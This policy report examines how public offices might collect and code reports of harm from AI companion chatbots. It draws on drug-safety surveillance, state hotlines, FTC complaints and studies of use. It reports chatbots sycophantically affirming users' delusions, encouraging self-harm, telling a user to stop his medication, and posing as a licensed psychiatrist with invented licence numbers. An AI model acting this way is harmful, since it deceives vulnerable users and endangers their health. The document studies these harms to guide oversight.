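# Designing public reporting systems for harm from AI companions

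## AI companions, the harms people report, and how safety reporting works

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. It runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words from patterns in a large body of writing. Some people have come to harm during or after long relationships with these chatbots, and government offices have begun asking the public to report such harm. The first state initiatives in the United States date from 2026. These offices need an intake system, which is the form, phone line, staff and database used to receive and handle reports. Drug and vaccine regulators have run intake systems for decades, and most of the working methods come from them.

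### Which chatbots count

*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes companions more narrowly than the definition above, as products that companies market as sources of friendship, emotional support or romance. This definition would include Character.AI, Replika and Nomi but exclude ChatGPT and Gemini, which are sold as general assistants.

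Many people use general-purpose assistants as companions too, though. The fullest discussion of this is in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature. *AI Chatbots* cites a 2025 British survey in which 79% of teenagers had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the one they preferred. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who sought emotional support from AI used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS concluded that separating "AI companions" from chatbots used as companions has no policy benefit, because the risks come from the language model and from design features that both kinds share. One such feature is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

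However, the type of product may well affect how dangerous a conversation becomes. JCOTS also describes a test in which researchers simulated adolescents in a mental health emergency. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion apps 22.2% of the time. This gives an office reason to record which product a person used. But if the office rejected reports about assistants, it would miss most of the use it is trying to monitor.

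### How many people use them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In the same survey, 10% of adults used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used one for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). JCOTS gives 14% for the two uses together, which appears to be the sum of 10% and 4% and would double-count anyone who does both.

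*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure, with 27% of adult internet users classed as "AI companion users" in a May 2026 survey. The centre counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Within that group, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those shares equal about 5% and 2% of adult internet users, which is not far from Pew's figure for companionship.

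For teenagers the spread is wider still. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that half of Americans aged 13 to 17 used companions regularly. Yet in a Pew survey from the same year, which JCOTS cites, only 9% of teenagers had used Character.AI. Differences of that size must come largely from what each survey counted as a companion. Questions about specific uses give steadier answers:

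- In Pew's teen survey, as Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported, 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.
- Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That is about a third of the whole age group.
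- In Australia 8% of children aged 10 to 17 had used a marketed companion, according to eSafety, while 79% had used either a companion or an assistant.

The newest figure comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% of them had used AI as a companion.

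### What people report

The most serious reports concern suicide and self-harm. JCOTS records the deaths of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after conversations with Character.AI and a 13-year-old girl who had used the same service. Families have also sued makers of general assistants over such harms, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits.

In a second group of cases, the user loses touch with reality. The New York Times reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, who became wrongly convinced over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. According to JCOTS, the newspaper later documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbots.

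Users' dependency tends to become apparent when a company changes the product. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and users attached to the old model protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) uses the episode to show that a general-purpose assistant can sustain "companion-like" relationships.

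Sexual content reaches minors too. Two Texas families allege in a federal complaint filed in December 2024 that Character.AI exposed a girl to sexualised conversations from the age of nine. eSafety found that none of the four companion services it questioned about the third quarter of 2025 had robust age checks, which made such cases possible.

Chatbots also give professional advice under false credentials. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI over a chatbot named Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

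Some of these categories describe what happens to a person (suicide, delusion and dependency), while others describe what a chatbot produces (sexual content and false credentials). The difference matters when an office codes its reports. A reporter, meaning the person who submits the report whether or not they suffered the harm, may describe a chatbot's output before any injury has followed. Safety reporting uses the deliberately neutral term "adverse event" for something bad that happens to a person during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

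### How strong the evidence of causation is

JCOTS reviewed the research in the summer of 2026 and found growing evidence that chatbot use correlates with emotional and relational harm, but little evidence of causal links that would hold across a population. Most of the studies were small or used unrepresentative samples, and most lasted days or weeks. The products also change so fast that a finding about a chatbot in 2022 may not apply to the same chatbot in 2024.

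Loneliness is an example of a harm that is hard to attribute to AI use. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Heavy use may displace friends, or lonely children may go looking for someone to talk to. Gallup's researchers found a similar link and, as Gault reports, said they could not tell which way it runs. Claypool relies on a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants largely decided how long to talk, so the direction is uncertain there too.

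Experiments can settle such questions for milder effects. JCOTS describes one that assigned 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those whose chatbots agreed with them uncritically later found conversation with people harder and less satisfying. It would be unethical to run such an experiment with suicide as the outcome.

JCOTS also summarises the closest evidence on severe harm, a 2026 study of chat logs. The researchers examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. These findings make it quite plausible that a chatbot could contribute to a death, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens, because everyone in the study had already reported harm.

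JCOTS still recommended legislation. It argued that documented harm to individuals has been enough to change the rules for other unsafe products, and that waiting for better evidence lets harm accumulate. It acknowledged that acting sooner risks imposing untested policies. It also listed the lack of incident reporting among the obstacles to learning more.

### Passive surveillance

Medicine has long had a similar gap. A drug trial may enrol a few thousand people for a few months, and then millions take the drug for years. Regulators fill part of the gap with passive surveillance, which is safety monitoring that relies on reports people choose to send in.

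Three schemes are the usual models for safety reporting. Britain started the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The scheme was initially open only to doctors and dentists, but anyone can now use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds reports about medicines in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, or FAERS. Patients and health professionals report voluntarily, while manufacturers must pass on reports that reach them. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS, in 1990.

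All three work in much the same way. Someone notices an adverse event after using a product and reports it. They need only suspect, not prove, that the product caused it. Staff sort the reports by urgency, ask for missing details where they can, and enter them in a database. Analysts then use various statistical methods to look across many reports for a signal, which is a pattern that suggests a possible new risk and calls for investigation.

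The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows how safety reports can lead to an investigation and a product's withdrawal. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of infants who developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, after vaccination. The reports could not prove that the vaccine was the cause, since some infants develop the condition anyway, but they were enough for the CDC to recommend suspending its use while investigators compared affected infants with healthy ones. The comparison confirmed that the vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

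In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made adverse event reporting one of eight principles for governing advanced AI. They reasoned that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious outcome, so governments need information about what happens after release. They added that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new AI-specific powers.

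### Active surveillance

In active surveillance, researchers look for cases in a defined group of people, whether or not anyone reports them. The standard example is the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the electronic records of large health care organisations. Because these records show how many people received a vaccine and how many of them later fell ill, researchers can calculate the rate of illness and compare it with the rate among people who did not receive the vaccine.

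Nothing on that scale exists for AI companions, but two proposals in JCOTS's report would be steps towards it. One would have Virginia's behavioural health department collect data from local mental health services on crises associated with digital harms. The other, a bill before the US Congress called the SAFE BOTs Act, would direct the health secretary to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect the mental health of minors. Both would be slower and more expensive than a public form, and both would require someone to decide in advance which harms to look for.

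### Early warning without rates

Passive surveillance has its advantage there. A public form with room for a narrative, the reporter's account in their own words, can pick up a harm that nobody thought to ask about. It also reaches rare events. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a chatbot triggers a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000. A study of 1,000 users would have less than a one in ten chance of containing even a single case:

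1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

Among five million users, there would be about 500 cases. If only one in fifty led to a report, the office would still have ten accounts to compare. Reports also arrive continuously, which is useful when a company may change its product several times in the time it takes to publish a study.

What reports cannot supply is a rate. The number an office receives, R, depends on three quantities:

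R = N × p × q

Here N is the number of users, p the share who suffer the event, and q the share of those events that anyone reports. The office sees only R, the number of reports. In an invented example, Product A has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 have a crisis, and one crisis in ten is reported, so the office receives 10 reports. Product B has 200,000 users, of whom 60 have a crisis, and one in twenty is reported, so the office receives 3. By report count, Product A looks more than three times as bad, but a user of Product B is three times as likely to have a crisis.

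Over three months in 2025, according to eSafety, Character.AI confirmed 642 reports of self-harm material that broke its rules, Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi 2. Chub AI had no such figure because its terms of service did not specifically mention self-harm. The differences between the services mostly reflect their size, their rules and how easily users could complain.

Reports alone also cannot prove that a chatbot caused harm, and coincidence is a serious problem with products this popular. Claypool cites an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that about 1,500 suicidal people may be talking to ChatGPT in any week because so many people use it. Some of them would die whatever the chatbot wrote, and their families might reasonably report the conversations they found afterwards. To judge whether the chatbot had caused additional deaths, investigators would need to know how many deaths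 to expect among similar people who did not use it, and that number has to come from outside the reporting system.

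## Choosing the purpose and the agency

Before an office writes a reporting form, it has to decide what it will do with the reports. The four usual purposes are finding new risks, enforcing the law, helping the person who reports, and informing legislation. Many offices will want all four, but each purpose requires different questions and legal powers, and changes what the office can promise people who report.

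Take a real complaint. In March 2025 a mother in Utah contacted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, about her son, who was in the middle of a delusional breakdown. She reported that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had paid nothing for the service. She wanted help in stopping the advice, and she could not find a phone number for OpenAI. Her account is one of several in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, which draws on a public records request. What staff should do with such a report depends on the purpose of the system:

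| Purpose | What staff would ask her | What the office needs | What it can promise her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new risks | When did your son change, and what else was going on in his life? Had this happened before? | Authority to store health information and to contact her again | Analysts will compare her report with others |
| Enforcing the law | What exactly did the chatbot write? Do you still have the conversation? How did the company describe the product? | A law that the company may have broken, and the power to demand its records | An investigator will check whether the law covers the case |
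| Helping the reporter | Is your son safe now? Who is treating him? | Trained staff, and agreements with crisis and mental health services | Someone will call her within a stated time |
| Informing legislation | What did you try, and why did it fail? | A mandate to report to lawmakers | Her account will count in a public summary that leaves out her name |

Finding new risks requires the widest scope, because staff cannot list in advance a harm that nobody has described yet. They have to accept reports that fit no category and suggest no offence. Enforcement needs a narrower scope, because investigators can act only under a particular statute and want to screen out whatever it does not cover. They may have little use for the son's medical history, which an analyst looking for new risks would consider essential. They also cannot say much while a case is open, so a reporter may hear nothing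 for a year.

Helping people is the most expensive purpose because it has to be done right away. An analyst can read reports once a month, but the Utah family needed an answer that day. An office that cannot respond that quickly should say so at the top of the form and give the number of a crisis line. Legislators can wait longer. They will want to know which harms existing law does not cover and how common each harm is. They can learn the first from the narratives in reports, but not the second.

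Some of these purposes interfere with each other. In American aviation, pilots and other workers send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while the Federal Aviation Administration handles enforcement. The two are separate because pilots often report their own mistakes. People who report a chatbot usually have less to fear from the law, so the case for separate offices is weaker here. But a user may need to mention illegal drugs, or threats he made against someone, to explain what happened, and he may leave these out if he expects a prosecutor to read the form.

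### Pennsylvania's licensing hotline

Pennsylvania chose to enforce one kind of law, professional licensing. In February 2026 its Department of State, which oversees professional licences, opened an online form, a phone line and an email address for complaints about chatbots that practise a profession without a licence. The department's *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot* invites reports from anyone who has had a "negative experience" with a chatbot providing unlicensed health care, or who thinks this may be happening to someone else. The department promises that its "trained experts will review every complaint submitted".

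So far the promise has been easy to keep. The department assigned 12 employees to an AI task force. By March it had received nearly a dozen complaints and was reviewing about 10 cases, according to the Shapiro Administration's *Governor Shapiro Holds Roundtable Discussion with Attorney General Sunday*. White's *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* put the count at 18 in May, but a low count does not mean that the harm is rare.

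The state has advertised the form more broadly than its licensing powers justify. The governor's office has called it an "AI companion bot complaint form", and in June a department spokesperson encouraged residents to report any concerning actions by a chatbot. But licensing law does not cover a case in which a teenager becomes suicidal after months with a companion that never claimed to be a doctor. That case might be a matter for the state's attorney general, who enforces the consumer protection law. The Shapiro Administration's *Pennsylvania Families Impacted by Predatory AI Speak Out* describes an agreement between the two offices to share information about complaints and refer cases to each other. This helps the family only if staff recognise that the complaint belongs with the other office and tell the family where they sent it.

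On 1 May the department filed its first lawsuit from this work, against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account with his government email address and searched for "psychiatry". He chose Emilie, the character that presented itself as a psychiatrist, and wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a number that the state knew was invalid.

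By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The state did not need to find any of these users, because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. The investigator knew which product he was using and had seen the whole conversation. Most members of the public who file reports will know neither the exact product nor everything that was said, and most will be reporting an injury whose cause is uncertain.

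It is unclear whether the public form contributed to the case. A department spokesperson told White that the source of the complaint was "confidential". Governor Josh Shapiro told CNN that he had "challenged" the department to try the technology and see what risks it posed. In his February budget address, before the form opened, he said the state had already found bots claiming to hold Pennsylvania medical licences (Altoona Mirror, *State targets AI misinformation*, 2026).

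Journalists then repeated the exercise without any complaints to guide them. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. Under the same conditions, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The Replika character at first declined to give medical advice, and gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

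If staff can reproduce a harm in an afternoon, they can find it faster by testing chatbots than by waiting for the public to report it. A public form is most useful for harms that staff cannot easily reproduce, such as a dependency or delusion that grows over months of private conversation. Pennsylvania built its form for reports of chatbots claiming false credentials, which is among the easiest harms to test for.

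The companies' defence also affects which questions an enforcement form should include. Character.AI responded to the suit by pointing to disclaimers that tell users to treat its characters as fiction. Kindroid told White that its model invents a licence number to match the role, just as it would invent a patient's history. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that disclaimers get through to users. People filing reports could help settle this by recording whether the user saw a disclaimer and whether they believed the chatbot anyway.

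### Florida's form and the Future of Life Institute

Florida announced a form for reporting harm, whether or not a law was broken. On 9 March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to develop it with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI. Any member of the public, including parents, teachers and counsellors, will be able to use the AI Harms Reporting Form (Hardin, 2026, *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life*). The state will analyse the reports to inform state and federal legislation and regulation.

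The form does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The announcement gave no launch date and did not name the agency that would receive the reports or the legal powers it would use. These omissions matter more than the delay because, without a named agency, nobody can say whether a parent who reports a child in danger will get a call back.

The same partnership is to produce a curriculum that trains crisis counsellors to recognise distress, dependency and behavioural harm linked to AI. This sensibly complements the form, because counsellors meet people who would never think of reporting a chatbot, and they can describe symptoms more precisely than most relatives can. But people find more of what they have learned to look for, so if reports rise after the training, analysts will have to work out how much of the rise comes from better recognition and how much from new harm.

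There are good arguments for Florida's choice of partner. Few state offices employ anyone who has studied AI companions, and an advocacy group can bring both knowledge and a strong wish to see the job finished. Health regulators routinely work with interested groups. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) consults charities and people with personal experience of mental illness in its project on digital mental health products, as its *Digital Mental Health Technology* describes. It also consults clinicians, researchers and industry.

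FLI has already reached conclusions on the questions that the form is supposed to help answer. In the announcement, FLI co-founder Meia Chita-Tegmark said that evidence shows "again and again" that these systems lead to suicidal, delusional and violent ideation. JCOTS reviewed the research a few months later and was far less certain about causation. Days before the announcement, FLI had also publicised 33 principles for AI, one of which concerns companies that exploit children through emotional attachment. If the reports later support a law along those lines, the companies will argue that a campaigner for the law designed the form used to collect the evidence.

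They might have a point even if everyone acted in good faith, because a form's wording can influence what people report. The announcement describes the form as a way to report harm "caused by" an AI product, so a reporter would have to decide whether the product caused the harm before starting the form. In a hypothetical case, asking "How did the chatbot manipulate you?" will produce different accounts than asking "What happened?"

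The state can still accept help from FLI, which can suggest harms to ask about and explain how the products work. The state should write the final wording itself, publish the earlier drafts, and ask clinicians and companies to comment on them. It should also keep the reports itself, because an advocacy group doesn't need to see identifiable accounts of people's breakdowns.

### The FTC's general database

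People were reporting harm from chatbots before any state had a form for it. Many of their complaints went to the FTC, which stores them in its Consumer Sentinel database. The FTC takes reports online and by phone, and adds others from partner organisations such as the Better Business Bureau. Only law enforcement agencies can search the database, which they use to spot trends and choose targets for investigation. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* explains that the reports are unverified and that the agency does not intervene in individual disputes.

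Chatbots account for a tiny share of this material. Sentinel received 6.5 million reports in 2024. In 2025, Gizmodo requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. If the yearly total was similar, about one report in 70,000 concerned ChatGPT. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers a separate request, which produced about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

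Many of the complaints, which the news site FedScoop posted as *Responsive Complaints* (2025), concern subscriptions, billing and lost files. One describes a fake job scheme run from a website with "openai" in its address. Several with nothing obvious in common are labeled "Other-Other Update", which would not help an analyst find the serious ones. Among them is a message that begins "This may not be the right place for this", from a parent who had talked to ChatGPT after a son's funeral and was horrified by what it wrote.

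Still, serious cases reached the database, though nobody had designed it to receive them. Besides the Utah complaint, Gizmodo published one from a Virginia user in their early sixties who had gone more than 24 hours without sleep, believing that assassins were hunting them. Another user, in Washington state, had asked ChatGPT to confirm that they were not hallucinating, and it did. Together, these complaints would have given an analyst good reason to look into chatbots and delusions. The FTC may have done so. It opened an inquiry into Character.AI and six other chatbot providers in 2025, but it has not said whether it is using the complaints to investigate any AI service, and the public learned of the pattern from journalists.

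A general database is worst at handling reporters' expectations. The Virginia user asked for an investigation of the chat logs, contact from a person at OpenAI, a written acknowledgement of harm, and compensation. A user in North Carolina ended a long complaint about stolen ideas by asking for help and saying they felt very alone. The FTC told FedScoop that it does not respond to every complaint. That policy is reasonable for a fraud database with millions of entries, but some of these people were writing during a crisis.

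### A dedicated line or an added category

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks that AI needs its own reporting channel. In January 2026, *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposed an online portal for state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in each state. Frazier argues that a separate channel can collect more precise information and get it to the right people faster than adding AI to an existing system, just as Americans call 811 rather than 911 before they dig a hole. He also argues that people are less likely to find the right place to report if AI is one of several technologies on a longer list.

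The 811 comparison works less well for AI companions. People know when they are about to dig, but a mother whose son has stopped taking his medication may see a psychiatric emergency, a bad product or a family quarrel, and may not think of AI until someone asks. She won't call a dedicated line unless doctors, schools and crisis services know to send her there.

Frazier would also collect positive and neutral experiences, to balance the complaints and give a fuller picture of how people use AI. He accepts that those who write in may not represent the public. But praise from volunteers is no more representative than complaints are, and a company could easily encourage satisfied customers to send it. Nor would it supply the missing number of users, for which surveys such as Pew's are a better source. Reading favourable reviews would also add to a small office's work.

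His strongest suggestion is that all 50 states should share one system, possibly under the National Association of Attorneys General. Pooling matters a great deal for rare harms. Suppose, to invent an example, that a new kind of harm leads to 20 reports a year across the country. A state with 4% of the population would expect 0.8 of them. If the reports arrive independently of each other, the chance that this state receives none in a given year is

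e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45

In almost half of years, the state would receive no reports, and in most of the others it would receive only one, with nothing to compare it to. A shared system would have all 20 reports. States that insist on separate forms could get much of the same benefit by agreeing on common questions.

The cheaper option is to add a category to an existing complaint system. Colorado took a similar approach when its Attorney General's office, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser alerts parents to dangers of social AI chatbots* (2025), told residents to use the state's general fraud-reporting website if they believed a chatbot company was breaking the law. The staff, database and legal authority were already in place. The FTC also lists the office as a contributor to Consumer Sentinel, so complaints it receives can reach investigators elsewhere.

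But the Utah mother would probably not have thought of her son's breakdown as fraud, and she could hardly have known whether OpenAI had broken the law. A category added to an existing form also keeps that form's questions, which tend to be about money. A state can avoid most of these problems by setting up a separate public page and phone number, each with its own questions, and storing the answers in the existing database. Dedicated pages appear to be rare so far, and most of the attention to chatbots in other states has come through lawsuits.

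### Yellow Card and California's SB 53

A third possibility is to send the reports to a specialist safety system. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA runs, already has trained analysts and decades of experience with reports from the public. After feedback, the agency made it clearer on the Yellow Card website that people can report problems with digital mental health technology. It also helped publish guides that show patients, teachers and nurses how to recognise products regulated as medical devices and report concerns about them.

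That last condition is a problem for AI companions. In Britain a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating an illness. An app sold as a treatment for depression would qualify, but a companion sold for friendship or general wellbeing normally would not, even if a depressed user had the same conversation with both. Companies are careful about how they describe their products. When White asked Replika about the false licence number, the company replied that its product "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one". If a reporting scheme follows the device rules, whether it counts a user's injury therefore depends on how the company markets the product. An office that copies the Yellow Card should use the same methods but accept reports according to how people used the chatbot.

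California has a public channel with a different restriction, which is that it takes reports of "critical safety incidents." SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, created a way for both developers and members of the public to report these incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53* (2025)). The legislature's findings for the law mention a report to the governor in which Bommasani and colleagues had recommended adverse event reporting for AI. The office now accepts incident reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

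The term covers extreme events. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A case in which a chatbot encouraged one teenager to kill himself would be unlikely to meet any of these tests, so the portal would probably be the wrong place for a parent to report such a death.

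Even so, SB 53 requires developers to report too, which none of the companion forms does. Large developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but they have only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). An office that receives reports from both the company and the public can compare the two accounts. From 2027, the emergency office must also publish anonymised totals in an annual report to the legislature and the governor, which cannot include trade secrets (statute text reproduced by CounselStack). A state could write the same duties into a law on AI companions, with a definition of harm suited to companions.

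### Which agency should run the system

Attorneys general are the obvious candidates because they have done most of the enforcement. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, in what *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes as the first chatbot harm case from any state. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). An attorney general can generally demand a company's records, and consumer protection law covers both companions and general assistants.

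Those powers may matter when a company fails. By October 2026, Character Technologies was in bankruptcy proceedings and still held users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale of the business or its data. An office that relied on the company to share chat logs voluntarily would have had little say in what happened to them.

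Attorneys general probably don't need a public form to find cases. The investigation by Illinois and other states began after a family filed a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024, and Pennsylvania's suit relied on the state's own investigator. Lawsuits, news reports and a few hours of testing have already given enforcers plenty of cases. The larger gap is in learning about harms that no one has sued over yet, which is a reason to make discovering new risks the reporting system's main purpose.

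A health department is better placed for that work. It employs people who can tell a first psychotic episode from a relapse, it has long experience with confidential records, and users may speak more freely to it than to a prosecutor. But it usually has no authority over chatbot companies, so it would need an agreement with the attorney general, similar to Pennsylvania's, under which it passes on reports that suggest a violation. It should normally ask the reporter's permission first, unless someone is in immediate danger.

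This costs more than a new category in a fraud database, and a state may have to pass a law before it can begin. A state with no budget for it could start with the attorney general's existing complaint system, if staff learn to recognise urgent cases and know whom to call. Families should not have to work out which agency does what. At Pennsylvania's roundtable in March, a parent whose daughter had been a victim of AI-generated deepfakes said that neither the police nor the school had known how to respond. The first page of any form should name the office that will read the report, list the other agencies that may receive it, and state whether anyone will reply.

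## Defining and coding the harms

Reports arrive as stories, so someone has to code them before staff can count or compare them. Coding means giving each report standard terms from a fixed list, so that accounts of the same harm are grouped together even when the reporters used different words. A single list of harms soon causes problems, although it is the obvious place to start.

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, put such a list on its web form for relatives to tick: hospitalisation, arrest, psychosis, delusions, anxiety, deaths, addictions, financial loss, isolation, divorce, "other", or the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child. The list mixes symptoms, such as delusions, with other people's responses to them, such as hospitalisation, and consequences that may come months later, such as losing a job. The number of ticks therefore doesn't measure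 severity, since a man who becomes delusional, goes into hospital and loses his job gets three ticks, but a man who dies may get only one. The "deaths" option doesn't specify who died, and no item describes what the chatbot wrote. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports from the project and had pairs of clinicians read the responses and code them afresh.

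JCOTS's list of six emotional and relational harms also mixes effects on users with chatbot output. One category is "encouragement to self- or other-oriented violence", and it is unclear whether this includes a case where a teenager read the encouragement and ignored it. The ambiguity hardly matters in a research summary for legislators, but it would make a count of cases unreliable.

### Separate fields

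Medical device regulators avoid the problem by keeping several lists. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)'s *Adverse Events Terminology* has one list for what went wrong with the device, another for the patient's signs and symptoms, and a third for the wider impact on health. Other lists cover the component involved and the investigation of the cause. If an infusion pump stops, the patient faints and an ambulance takes her to hospital, staff can choose a term for each event from the matching list. An analyst can then look up how often a stopped pump leads to a hospital stay.

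For AI companions, four fields cover most of what an analyst needs: what the chatbot did, what happened to the person, how serious the outcome was, and whom it affected. Take an invented report. A woman writes that her brother, who is 24, had talked to a companion app most nights since January. In March he told it that his flatmate was poisoning him, and the chatbot replied that he was right to trust his instincts. In April he hit the flatmate, who needed stitches. The police took the brother to hospital, where he stayed for nine days. A coder would open two linked records:

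| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The user | A third party (the flatmate) |
| Chatbot behaviour | Agreed with a suspicion that the user had raised | Same |
| Effect on the person | Belief that his flatmate was poisoning him; heavy use at night | Cut that needed stitches |
| Seriousness | Serious (hospital admission) | Not serious by the usual medical test |
| Certainty | Delusion: possible. Earlier mental illness: not mentioned | Injury: present |

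On the Human Line Project's list, the sister would probably have ticked delusions and hospitalisation, and the flatmate would have vanished from the data.

The coder records the delusion only as possible because the sister described a belief, not a diagnosis. Morrin and colleagues used four ratings: present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned, and explicitly absent. The last two are easy to confuse, which can lead to wrong conclusions. In their data, 54.7% of people who reported on themselves had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of those whose relatives or friends reported for them. But relatives and friends were never asked about earlier diagnoses. An analyst who read "not mentioned" as "explicitly absent" would conclude that they mostly report on people who had previously been well.

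The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets policy standards, also separates the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible questions from four existing sources and kept 29, of which seven are compulsory. They wanted countries to be able to compare reports on every kind of AI, so the categories are very broad. Loneliness and psychosis would both count as "psychological" harm. The product's name and version are optional, though an office that monitors companions can do little without them. The severity scale, which runs from "hazard" to "disaster", combines whether any harm happened with how bad it was. An office could use its own, more detailed codes for daily work and store the OECD's harm type next to them for comparison with other countries.

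### Seriousness

Under drug regulators' standard test, an event is serious if it kills the person, threatens their life at the time, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, leaves them with a lasting or significant disability, or causes a birth defect. Other events can also qualify if a doctor judges them medically important. Seriousness differs from severity, which is how intense a symptom was. A severe panic attack that passes at home is usually not serious in this sense, but a mild overdose is serious if the person is admitted to hospital overnight.

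Labeling a report serious can affect how quickly it must be sent. Drug companies generally have at most 15 calendar days to send in a report that meets the local criteria for fast handling, according to *ICH adopts E2D(R1) guideline* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Seriousness is normally one of those criteria. An office that takes reports on AI companions also needs a separate marker for urgency. Someone who is telling a chatbot tonight that they want to die may not have suffered any serious outcome yet, but staff should read a report about that person before one about a hospital stay that ended last year.

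The medical test also misses much of what people lose. Of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, 21.1% described a hospital admission, 16.8% a lost job, 9.2% a lost home and 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship. Only the hospital admissions would automatically count as serious. It is better to keep the medical test unchanged and add a second marker for major social loss, limited to a few checkable events such as losing a home, a job or custody of a child. Widening the definition of a serious case to include every break-up would make the suicide attempts hard to find, and nobody could compare the results with figures from medicine.

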